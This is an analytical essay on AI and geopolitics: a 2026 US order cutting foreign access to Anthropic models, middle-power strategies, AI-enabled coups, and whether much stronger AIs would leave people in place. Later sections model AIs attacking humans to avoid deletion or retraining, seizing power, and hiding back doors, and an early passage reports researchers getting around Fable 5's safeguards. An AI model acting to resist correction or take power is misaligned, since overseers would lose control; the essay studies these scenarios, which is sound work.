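Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order gave no specific reason and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. The order treated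 Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan no better than other countries, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order was prompted by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions. Foreign users got Fable 5 back the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government on wider access to Mythos 5 for its partners at home and abroad.

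OpenAI, another American company, released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June to only about 20 companies, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a wider release followed in July, after more testing. The White House denied giving permission, because an executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. But GovConWire quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The government could evidently control access without a licensing law.

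The episode suggests that US allies could do little if Washington used access to coerce them. Anthropic and Lutnick both credited the reversal to talks between the company and the government, and neither mentioned pressure from allies. Washington made no demands of its allies during the 18 days, so the episode is not evidence that it would use access this way.

Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the cut-off as a "wake-up call". Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). European data centres alone would not have helped, because the US order bound an American company and covered foreigners wherever they were.

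### Four scenarios for middle powers

How much a cut-off would hurt a country depends on what else it could use. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, bases four scenarios on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is how much better the top models are than free or inexpensive ones.

Fast progress and a large gap produce what the study calls Chokepoint World. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, and access to huge amounts of computing power brings large gains. The American lead over China grows, and US security agencies push to restrict the best models because of their potential uses in cyberattacks and war. Some allied governments might get special access, but the public abroad would not.

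The study's other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. If the gap is small, a country that loses access to American models can switch to a free one that is nearly as good. How quickly its companies and government put AI to use then matters more.

Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that control of a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in those that pose the greatest threat to middle powers. Their example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But Taiwan took decades to build its position, and a country that starts now may not have that long.

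Other advice differs mainly in what middle powers should do first. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that they invest in one or two specialist niches, block foreign takeovers of the companies involved, and trade what those companies make for guaranteed access to advanced models. It argues that deliberate alignment with the United States or China is the most coherent choice for many countries. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can compete in adopting frontier AI.

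Adopting AI makes a country richer but also more vulnerable to losing access to it. If a country supplied 2% of an AI company's revenue but ran its hospitals and tax offices on that company's models, a cut-off would hurt the country far more than the company.

### Joint action and hedging

No middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but together they can keep meaningful control over their technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The most ambitious version of this idea is a jointly owned frontier model. In an interview that Reed summarises, Anton Leicht estimates this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, slightly more than American private investment in AI in 2024, though that investment has since risen a great deal.

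The members may find it easier to raise the money than to cooperate. Each would gain from having the model even if the others paid for it. The project would probably also need American-designed chips, so the United States could delay it by refusing to sell them.

In his column for The Straits Times, Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can escape their dependence and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make it worse. His view is compatible with that of Brookings, because middle powers that work together could keep more choices than they would have alone and still lose ground to the United States and China.

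Some countries are trying to work with both the United States and China. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June. Pax Silica is an American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. It has minerals and cheap electricity that both sides want. Its government signed a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves the American chip company Nvidia, and local officials say Chinese investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

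The US State Department has since warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they take a substantial part in rival projects. The United States may therefore soon make countries choose between Pax Silica and those projects.

### Davidson's two-stage plan

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, assumes a much larger gap in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, which might leave the United States with 99% of the world's economic output. He argues that middle powers should bargain before then, while the United States still needs their help to stay ahead of China.

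In the first stage, they would trade chips and diplomatic support for continued access to frontier AI. Their alternative would be to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Davidson admits that few governments would consider this today, but he thinks their bargaining position depends on it.

The post says middle powers could also secure access by hosting data centres or buying large stakes in AI companies. Later they might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Kill switches would probably be very hard to negotiate, because the United States would have to accept a serious security risk.

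Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI has to be combined with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If competition kept AI prices low, much of the gain would go to the skilled people and to the owners of the factories and brands. This becomes less likely if AI and robots can replace the people, factories and brands too.

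In the second stage, middle powers would ask the United States to build superintelligent systems that refuse to help crush other states, as a safeguard in case it pulls far ahead anyway. Davidson thinks Americans might give up the option of conquest in return for economic cooperation and a lower risk of attack, since they could still become as rich as they liked.

Davidson also raises the main objection, which is that the promise binds the United States only if Americans cannot undo it by retraining the system, replacing it with a stronger one or destroying the data centres where it runs. They would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which he says might seem "insane" to them. Other states would also struggle to verify the promise. They would need to know who would win if people tried to take back control, and inspecting the system's training would not show them that.

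A weaker version may be more realistic. If officials needed a year and thousands of people to retrain the systems that run their armed forces, other states would have some warning. The promise still would not be permanent, but power would shift more slowly, which leaves more room for a deal. Davidson also wants middle powers to ask early to see the rules that govern AI in the US government, because their leverage will shrink as the American lead grows.

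### Against a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A state with such a lead would be in the position of the man in *De Cive* whom all the others together could not resist.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from late 2025, argues that access to AI will largely decide which states prevail. Once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Middle powers have little chance of catching up or of forcing a superpower to stop. They can ally with one superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". That superpower would have to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid an extremely destructive war with its rival. Even then, the ally would depend on the winner's goodwill.

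These bleak outcomes depend heavily on the assumption that AI outweighs everything else. According to figures for May 2025, the United States had three times as much computing power as all other countries combined. That did not give it the military power to dominate China or Russia, both of which have nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to turn better AI into weapons, factories and defences that its rivals could not match or destroy in time.

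A coalition can restrain the leading state only while its members together could do it serious harm. If AI gave one state a large enough military lead to prevent that harm, even an alliance that included China would fail. Middle powers might therefore do better to restrict exports together than to form a military alliance. Either ASML or Taiwan's chipmakers could delay chip production alone, so an embargo would not need every supplier to join. But the leading state could punish whichever supplier acted, and the others would have to share the losses.

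**Supply leverage.** States that supply the leader can threaten an embargo if it refuses them access to its AI, but an embargo hurts the leader only until it can replace the lost supplies. Suppose the embargo costs the leader 10 a year, and refusing access is worth 25 to it in total. If the leader needs four years to build a replacement, the embargo costs it 40 and the threat should work. If AI helps it build one in two years, the embargo costs only 20 and the leader can ignore the threat.

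The leader's existing chips would also keep working, so an embargo does the most damage while the leader's computing power is growing fast. If that power would otherwise double every year, losing a year's supply would leave the leader with half the computing power it expected.

The United States has leverage over its suppliers too. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. Neither could easily start an embargo, so their chokepoints are probably more useful for discouraging a cut-off than for winning new concessions.

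**A second great power.** If the United States and China both pull far ahead of everyone else but stay close to each other in strength, middle powers keep some bargaining power. Both would want their minerals, markets and support, unless the two agreed to divide the middle powers between them. If China also falls far behind the United States, a threat to turn to China loses most of its force. The threat is less believable from Japan, which relies on American protection against China, than from Kazakhstan.

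**Resistance to occupation.** Occupying a hostile country may remain difficult, but a state that can cripple another's economy by withdrawing AI has less need to occupy it. In the interview with Reed, Leicht warns that a dominant power might demand land, a military base or a resource from a country with nothing to bargain with. Nuclear weapons would help Britain and France deter an invasion if Fearon is right that no attacker could be sure of destroying those weapons. They would do little to prevent a loss of access to AI, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over it.

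**Norms and self-restraint.** The norm against conquest protects borders, but no comparable norm obliges a state to share its technology. The United States is more likely to restrain itself while its companies want foreign customers and its government wants foreign suppliers. If it no longer needed either, other countries would depend for protection on the values of its leaders and voters, or on AI systems that refused to carry out certain orders.

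### Will the lead be small or brief?

One argument that any lead will be small is that knowledge spreads. Followers can hire researchers, study published work and use distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a narrow and probably shrinking period in which American leadership can shape the spread of AI. Segal also notes that some researchers doubt more data and computing power will keep bringing steady gains.

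The June episode offers some direct evidence. When Anthropic repeated the tests behind the government's order, Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 and every other model Anthropic tested could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Foreigners who were denied Fable 5 could therefore still do these tasks with other models. But Anthropic had an interest in showing this, and the tasks were routine. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so the tests do not measure how far the strongest model is ahead of the rest.

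Even if a follower stays the same number of months behind, the gap in capability widens when progress speeds up. If AI capability doubles every two years, a follower six months behind has about 84% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, the same follower has only 25%. Restricting access to the leader's models could also lengthen the lag, because rivals need access to a model to distil it.

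Even a lead of a few months could be decisive if the leading state could use it to disarm rivals or stop them from catching up. If it can't, a short lead helps weaker states, because a leader that expects others to catch up has more reason to trade access for lasting agreements. Similarly, the victorious state in Ikenberry's account accepts limits on its power before it declines.

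## Does the survival of weak states tell us anything about citizens facing a ruler with AI?

A middle power that loses access to American AI still has its own land, police and government. A citizen lives on land that the ruler's police already patrol, and usually has to join with other citizens to bargain. If AI let a government run the country with little help from its people, citizens might be in a weaker position than most weak states.

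### Comparing a citizen with a weak state

| What protects a weak state | Closest counterpart for citizens | Where the counterpart falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Territory behind a border | Provinces and cities with their own elected governments | National forces are often there already |
| An army | Soldiers and police who refuse to attack fellow citizens | Citizens cannot command them |
| Recognised sovereignty | Constitutional rights that courts uphold | Courts need officials to carry out their rulings |
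| Foreign allies | Foreign governments, aid groups and exiles | The rule against outside interference limits what they can do |
| A government that bargains for it | Parties, unions, churches and professional associations | The ruler can ban, infiltrate or divide them |
| Leaving an alliance | Emigration | Each person needs a country that will take them, and leaves home and land behind |

The member states of a federation most resemble weak states, because they have territory, police and a government. But a member state can also oppress people. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent army paratroopers to escort the students in.

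Emigration gives citizens some leverage if the ruler needs them to stay. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and its government built the Berlin Wall largely because it was losing workers. A ruler who did not need workers would have less reason either to lock people in or to treat them well enough that they chose to stay.

Individual citizens have nothing equivalent to an army. Some take up arms anyway, but even successful guerrilla wars have killed very large numbers of civilians.

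### A safe state can have unsafe people

A state can keep its legal existence, territory and self-rule while its government kills its own people, as Cambodia did under the Khmer Rouge. After Vietnam invaded and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979, most governments treated the invasion as a breach of Cambodia's sovereignty. That September the UN General Assembly voted 71 to 35 to let the Khmer Rouge's delegates keep Cambodia's seat, so the rule that protects weak states from conquest helped one of the worst governments of the century.

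Governments have tried to limit this problem. In 2005 UN members agreed that they could act through the Security Council when a state fails to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes. The council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya in 2011, and the air campaign that followed helped overthrow the Libyan government. Russia and China, which had abstained in the Libya vote, later vetoed measures against Syria's government during its civil war.

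The survival of weak states is therefore not evidence that weak people are safe. But some of the reasons strong states hold back may also apply to rulers, especially where force would destroy something the rulers need.

### What rulers have needed from their people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their people largely because they depend on them. Governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even totalitarian ones have needed people to staff their police. Most people also obey the law and pay their taxes without being forced, which makes a country much easier to govern. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive.

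Citizens have leverage when many of them can together withhold something the ruler cannot quickly replace. Being useful is not enough by itself. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, but those workers had little leverage because they could rarely refuse to work or leave.

Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler. A general strike would stop work worth 20 to the ruler and raise the chance of an overthrow by 30 percentage points, because some soldiers would refuse to break it. The strike therefore threatens an expected loss of 50, and the ruler should grant any demand that would leave the ruler less than 50 worse off. If machines can do three-quarters of the strikers' work, and obedient security forces cut the added risk of overthrow to 2 percentage points, the expected loss falls to 7.

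Autocrats need capable citizens but already have reason to be wary of them. *Divergence of Modernization* (Park 2025) models a ruler whose schools make people more productive but also encourage civic habits that threaten the regime. The ruler invests in people at first, then cuts back as the country develops and the threat grows. If AI supplied the skilled work, an autocrat could cut back sooner and lose less.

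### How often has unarmed resistance worked?

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to end a regime, drive out an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

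Stephan and Chenoweth gave two main reasons why nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. More people will join an unarmed movement, and a government that attacks one is more likely to lose the support of its own officials and soldiers. Large-scale defections by security forces occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. But when they tested whether nonviolent methods made defections more likely, they found no significant effect. They suggested that civilians and officials sometimes changed sides when soldiers did not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

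Movements that a government crushes at the start rarely make such a list, which makes success look easier than it is. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this and asked specialists to look for missing failures. Their list of violent campaigns has a similar gap, because one of its main sources includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, repeated and extended the analysis. They found no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones, but also no sign that nonviolence backfires. For citizens facing a ruler with AI, the comparison with violence matters less than the fact that unarmed campaigns have often won.

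Nonviolent campaigns have won less often lately. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that their success rate reached 65% in the 1990s but fell below 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8%. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. That group is narrower than Chenoweth's, which also includes campaigns for independence.

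Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to changes in the movements. At their peaks, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7% of the population, compared with 1.3% after 2010. Recent movements have relied more on street protests, which disrupt an economy less than strikes do, and more than half have had a violent fringe. They also organise online, where governments can watch them. Chenoweth gives less weight to cleverer repression, but the two explanations are hard to separate, because governments infiltrate movements to provoke violence, and surveillance may be one reason fewer people join.

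Soldiers can still decide whether a ruler stays in power. In August 2024, Bangladesh's army chose not to fire on crowds defying a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India. The United Nations estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in the unrest, most of them shot by security forces.

### What oil money does to rulers

Oil-rich governments are a partial test of what happens when rulers do not need their people's taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for a say in government, that oil money pays for repression, and that oil makes a country richer without the changes in education and work that usually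 encourage democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil there. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit. If they are right, the effect of AI on democracy may depend on whether its profits go to governments, companies or the public.

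*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) borrows a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend oil money according to the threats they see to their power, and Oman's sultan faced a rebellion when he took power in 1970. By their explanation, rulers would have less reason to spend money on citizens if AI made rebellion hopeless.

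Norway shows that oil money does not always ruin a government, but it was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine discuss both Norway and the Congo in *The Intelligence Curse*. A forum commenter objects that the two countries differ in too many other ways to prove much about institutions.

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work but have few political rights, and employers can usually replace them. Citizens do much less of the work yet receive generous benefits, perhaps because they are few and the ruling families want their loyalty. These rulers have not needed most of their citizens' labour, but they have still needed people, whether citizens or foreigners, to run the country.

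### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of this dependence even if nobody planned to take power from the public. Companies and governments that used AI would outcompete those that relied on people. Pay for work has made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century. As that share fell, people would have less money to spend, and so less influence over what companies make. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI companies, police the country with machines, and use AI to write laws that few people could follow. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly do what their AI systems advised.

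Each loss of influence would make the next more likely. For example, companies could spend their AI profits lobbying against rules that protect workers. People might grow richer while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI companies could outbid them.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. Most of them neither work nor serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that voting rights have lasted because governments need the rest of the population. Nobody has seen whether those rights would survive if a government needed almost no one.

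*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while power stations, hospitals and the police still depended on people, their staff could strike. So far, progress shows little sign of stopping.

### Would rulers still pay for schools?

Drago and Laine make a related argument about incentives. They say powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. If AI did the work, a government would gain little from educating its citizens, and companies would gain little from hiring them. Companies would first stop recruiting junior staff, then replace more senior staff.

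Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a similar reliance on AI companies as a sign that the problem had begun.

However, a government with little incentive to help people might still help them if doing so became very cheap. Suppose an economy produces 100 and the government spends 20% of that on its people, so they receive 20. If AI made the economy ten times larger and the government cut their share to 4%, they would receive 40, twice as much as before. But they could do nothing if the government later cut their share to zero.

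To prevent this, Drago and Laine want to protect society against AI disasters without centralising control, develop AI that makes individuals more productive, and strengthen democratic institutions. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to their essays, proposes citizens' assemblies with members chosen by lot. Rich companies might find such assemblies harder to influence than elected politicians. But the assemblies would still need officials, soldiers or AI systems to carry out their decisions.

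### Coups with obedient machines

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power suddenly. Past plotters needed many people to cooperate, but with advanced AI, a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. People inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later used. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

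South Korea shows how much human reluctance can matter. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

Suppose a coup needs 20 military units, and each commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. If copies of the same AI system ran all 20 units, they would probably all obey or all refuse. The country's safety would then depend on how the system's developers had trained it and who could change it.

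In Gultasli's 2026 interview, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson said governments must not replace officials with AI that obeys every instruction. He also thinks AI could strengthen democracy if governments used it to learn what people want and to explain official decisions to them. That is plausible, but the same system could help a government identify its critics.

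Training AI to refuse illegal orders is a promising safeguard, but a ruler might have it retrained, just as the United States could retrain a system that refused to help crush other states. Spreading access to powerful AI would let other institutions resist, but it would also make misuse by criminals easier. A commenter in a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would also run a risk, because AI systems they trusted to seize power might keep it for themselves.

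Of these three arguments, the one about coups depends on the fewest changes to the world. It requires only AI that can run the security forces, whereas Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine assume that AI has also replaced most workers. A country could therefore be at risk of a coup while its people still had jobs and could strike.

### What could replace borders and alliances?

Borders and alliances protect a weak state by keeping some power out of its neighbour's control. Within a country, dividing control over AI and the security forces could protect citizens in a similar way. Legislatures, courts and provincial governments could have their own access to advanced AI, and their own experts to inspect the national government's systems. The law could require more than one office to approve any change to military AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access among several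 institutions, training AI to refuse to help with coups, and checking it for secret loyalties.

Courts could give citizens something like a state's recognised sovereignty, but only if the AI systems that ran the police obeyed court rulings. Provinces could keep their own police under human command, so that a national ruler could not control all the country's armed force with one instruction. National courts would also need the power to stop provinces from abusing their own residents, as Little Rock shows.

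Parties and unions let citizens act together, as a government lets the people of a small state act together. Citizens could bargain for shares in AI companies, or for a legal right to part of the income from AI, while their work still matters. Such a right would be safer if changing it required the consent of several institutions.

Foreign governments can shelter exiles and impose sanctions, but they rarely fight to save another country's citizens from their rulers. Citizens will therefore have to rely mainly on domestic institutions, and Norway's experience suggests building them before the money arrives. In the earlier example, citizens who could threaten a ruler with a loss of 50 might win such institutions, but those who could threaten a loss of only 7 probably could not.

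## Would AI systems far stronger than people leave people in place?

A ruler who controls a country through AI is still a person, who will grow old and may care what other people think. If AI systems held most of the power, those limits might disappear too. Some writers argue that people could still live safely beside much stronger AI, provided that both followed the same laws.

### A country to retire to

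The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine that they had to move to another country. They would look for a place that wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence down, and few would choose by comparing surveys of national values. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs the locals to respect property.

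Hanson thought people should judge future robots in the same way. In his view, law-abiding robots make good trading partners while they are about as capable as people, and once robots are vastly more capable, people could live on the income from their own assets. His main condition is that robots deal with people under the same law they use among themselves. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace among people who differ in looks, speech and behaviour.

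Courts and police protect a retiree abroad, but in Hanson's future the robots would probably run both. The robots would need a reason to keep enforcing the law for people who could no longer enforce it themselves. A foreign retiree also usually has no vote, so even if Hanson is right, people might keep their safety and wealth but lose self-rule.

### Would robbing people wreck the property system?

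In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, offers a reason for AI systems to keep enforcing the law. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution to allow it and would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear being next, and would work and invest less.

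Assadi proposes giving AIs wages and property, so that they would have the same reason to leave people's property alone. His argument does not require people to be useful, because robbing people who did no work would still make other owners nervous.

Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after the revolution, when the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. He says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner, so the case is weak evidence about what happens when the strong rob a single powerless group.

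The Cherokee are a closer comparison. By 1832 they had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States, and that year the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery anyway. Federal troops drove most of the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died. Assadi argues that this policy hurt Americans too, because other tribes stopped trusting their offers and the Indian Wars became more costly. But the settlers' land titles remained secure, and they had little reason to fear being next because the policy applied only to Indians.

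Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to make a similar distinction. They argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that AIs could respect one another's property while taking everything from people. They note that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and expect that the humans there would soon hold nearly all the power despite the law.

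Assadi replies that AIs will differ in ability and newer ones will keep making older ones obsolete. An older AI living on its savings would be in the same position as people. If the strongest AIs robbed people for being useless, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, objects that the strongest AIs could rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answers that computers are easy to break, so the victims could destroy what the attackers wanted.

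Suppose people's property is worth 10 to the strongest AIs and seizing it would cost them 1. If people produce nothing those AIs want, they gain 9 from robbery. If a strike by weaker AIs would cost them 20, they can still expect to gain from robbery as long as the chance of a strike is below 45%. Assadi's argument therefore depends on how strongly the weaker AIs would identify with people. The danger may be greatest early on, when people still own nearly everything and AIs have little property to protect.

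AIs might also be able to reassure one another. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trust. People could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them. Assadi doubts that AIs would find this easy either. Neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built system.

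He concedes that the argument fails if a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else, because it would have no other owners to worry about. This could happen if AI improved its own software so fast that each advance sped up the next, even without more chips. Assadi puts the chance of that at 5–10%, though he calls the data behind such estimates extremely noisy. Even without such rapid improvement, a few copies of one system might act together as a single owner.

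### Payoffs before and after AI rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade instead. They consider AIs with roughly human abilities whose goals differ from people's. Today a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it, which would stop the system from achieving its goals. A capable AI would expect this and have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein count deletion and retraining as attacks by people, and any attempt to disempower people permanently as an attack by AIs:

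| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect deletion.

Whether a right not to be deleted solves the problem depends on the exact numbers. Suppose that with this right, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the people who exploit its work get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if attacking a side that holds back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to keep it from fighting. They would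 have less than 2,999 left, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would then gain by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without courts, each side would be tempted to cheat:

| Payoff from one exchange | Without enforceable contracts | With them |
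|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One cheats | Cheat 5, victim 0 | 2 each |
| Both cheat | 1 each | 1 each |

A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But a successful attack would also end ordinary exchanges, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, each will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 exchanges, more than the 5,000 an attacker would gain from a surprise attack.

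This calculation counts distant gains as fully as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but it can defeat the argument. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is above 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.99, trade is worth at most 300, however long it lasts. If exchanges were daily, passing 5,000 would require valuing next year at least about 80% as much as this year, which is plausible, but if they were yearly, it would require almost perfect patience. Trade protects people only if there is a great deal of it compared with what an attacker could seize.

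Each side also has to trust the other. If lasting trade is worth C and the chance that the other side will keep trading is q, trading is better than attacking only if

q > 1,000/(C − 4,000).

When C is 5,001, q must be above 99.9%, so even a slight suspicion leads to war, but a q of about 17% is enough when C is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would itself build trust by showing that people intend to trade.

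### When people have nothing to sell

Trade protects people only while AIs gain something from them, as Olson's stationary bandit did from the people he taxed. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful to AIs long after AIs become better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work.

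They admit that the result changes if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. The AI would then have reason to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Their model also keeps the reward for attacking at 5,000 however rich trade makes the two sides. In reality, an attacker could also seize the wealth that trade had created. An AI that expected to become much stronger might trade peacefully for years, use the proceeds to buy chips and weapons, and attack once people could no longer fight back. The decision to attack would not be part of a repeated game, because the AI would not need people's cooperation afterwards.

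Salib and Goldstein reply that AI rights should come with duties. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and could take away the property of those that did. People could also prepare to cripple chip production if AIs attacked, which would hurt AIs more than it hurt people. These measures could deter an AI that was not yet sure of winning, but an AI could ignore them if it could first disable the courts and stop people from crippling chip production.

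They also claim that the rights would reduce danger more often than increase it. Weak AIs would be controllable anyway, and the strongest could kill everyone with or without rights. For those in between, war without rights is almost certain in their model, so granting rights can at worst delay it. But this conclusion depends heavily on war being almost certain. Suppose people have an even chance of surviving a war now, and granting rights leads to a 30% chance of a later war that they are sure to lose. If war without rights is certain, their chance of survival is 70% with rights and 50% without. But if war without rights is only 40% likely, their chance without rights is 80%, and granting rights makes them less safe.

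### Why people and AIs might fight anyway

People and AIs might fail to reach a deal even if both would lose by fighting. Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to this case and expects both of the model's main causes of war to be unusually strong. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between people and AIs to learn from. People may also be overconfident because they think of AIs as obedient tools.

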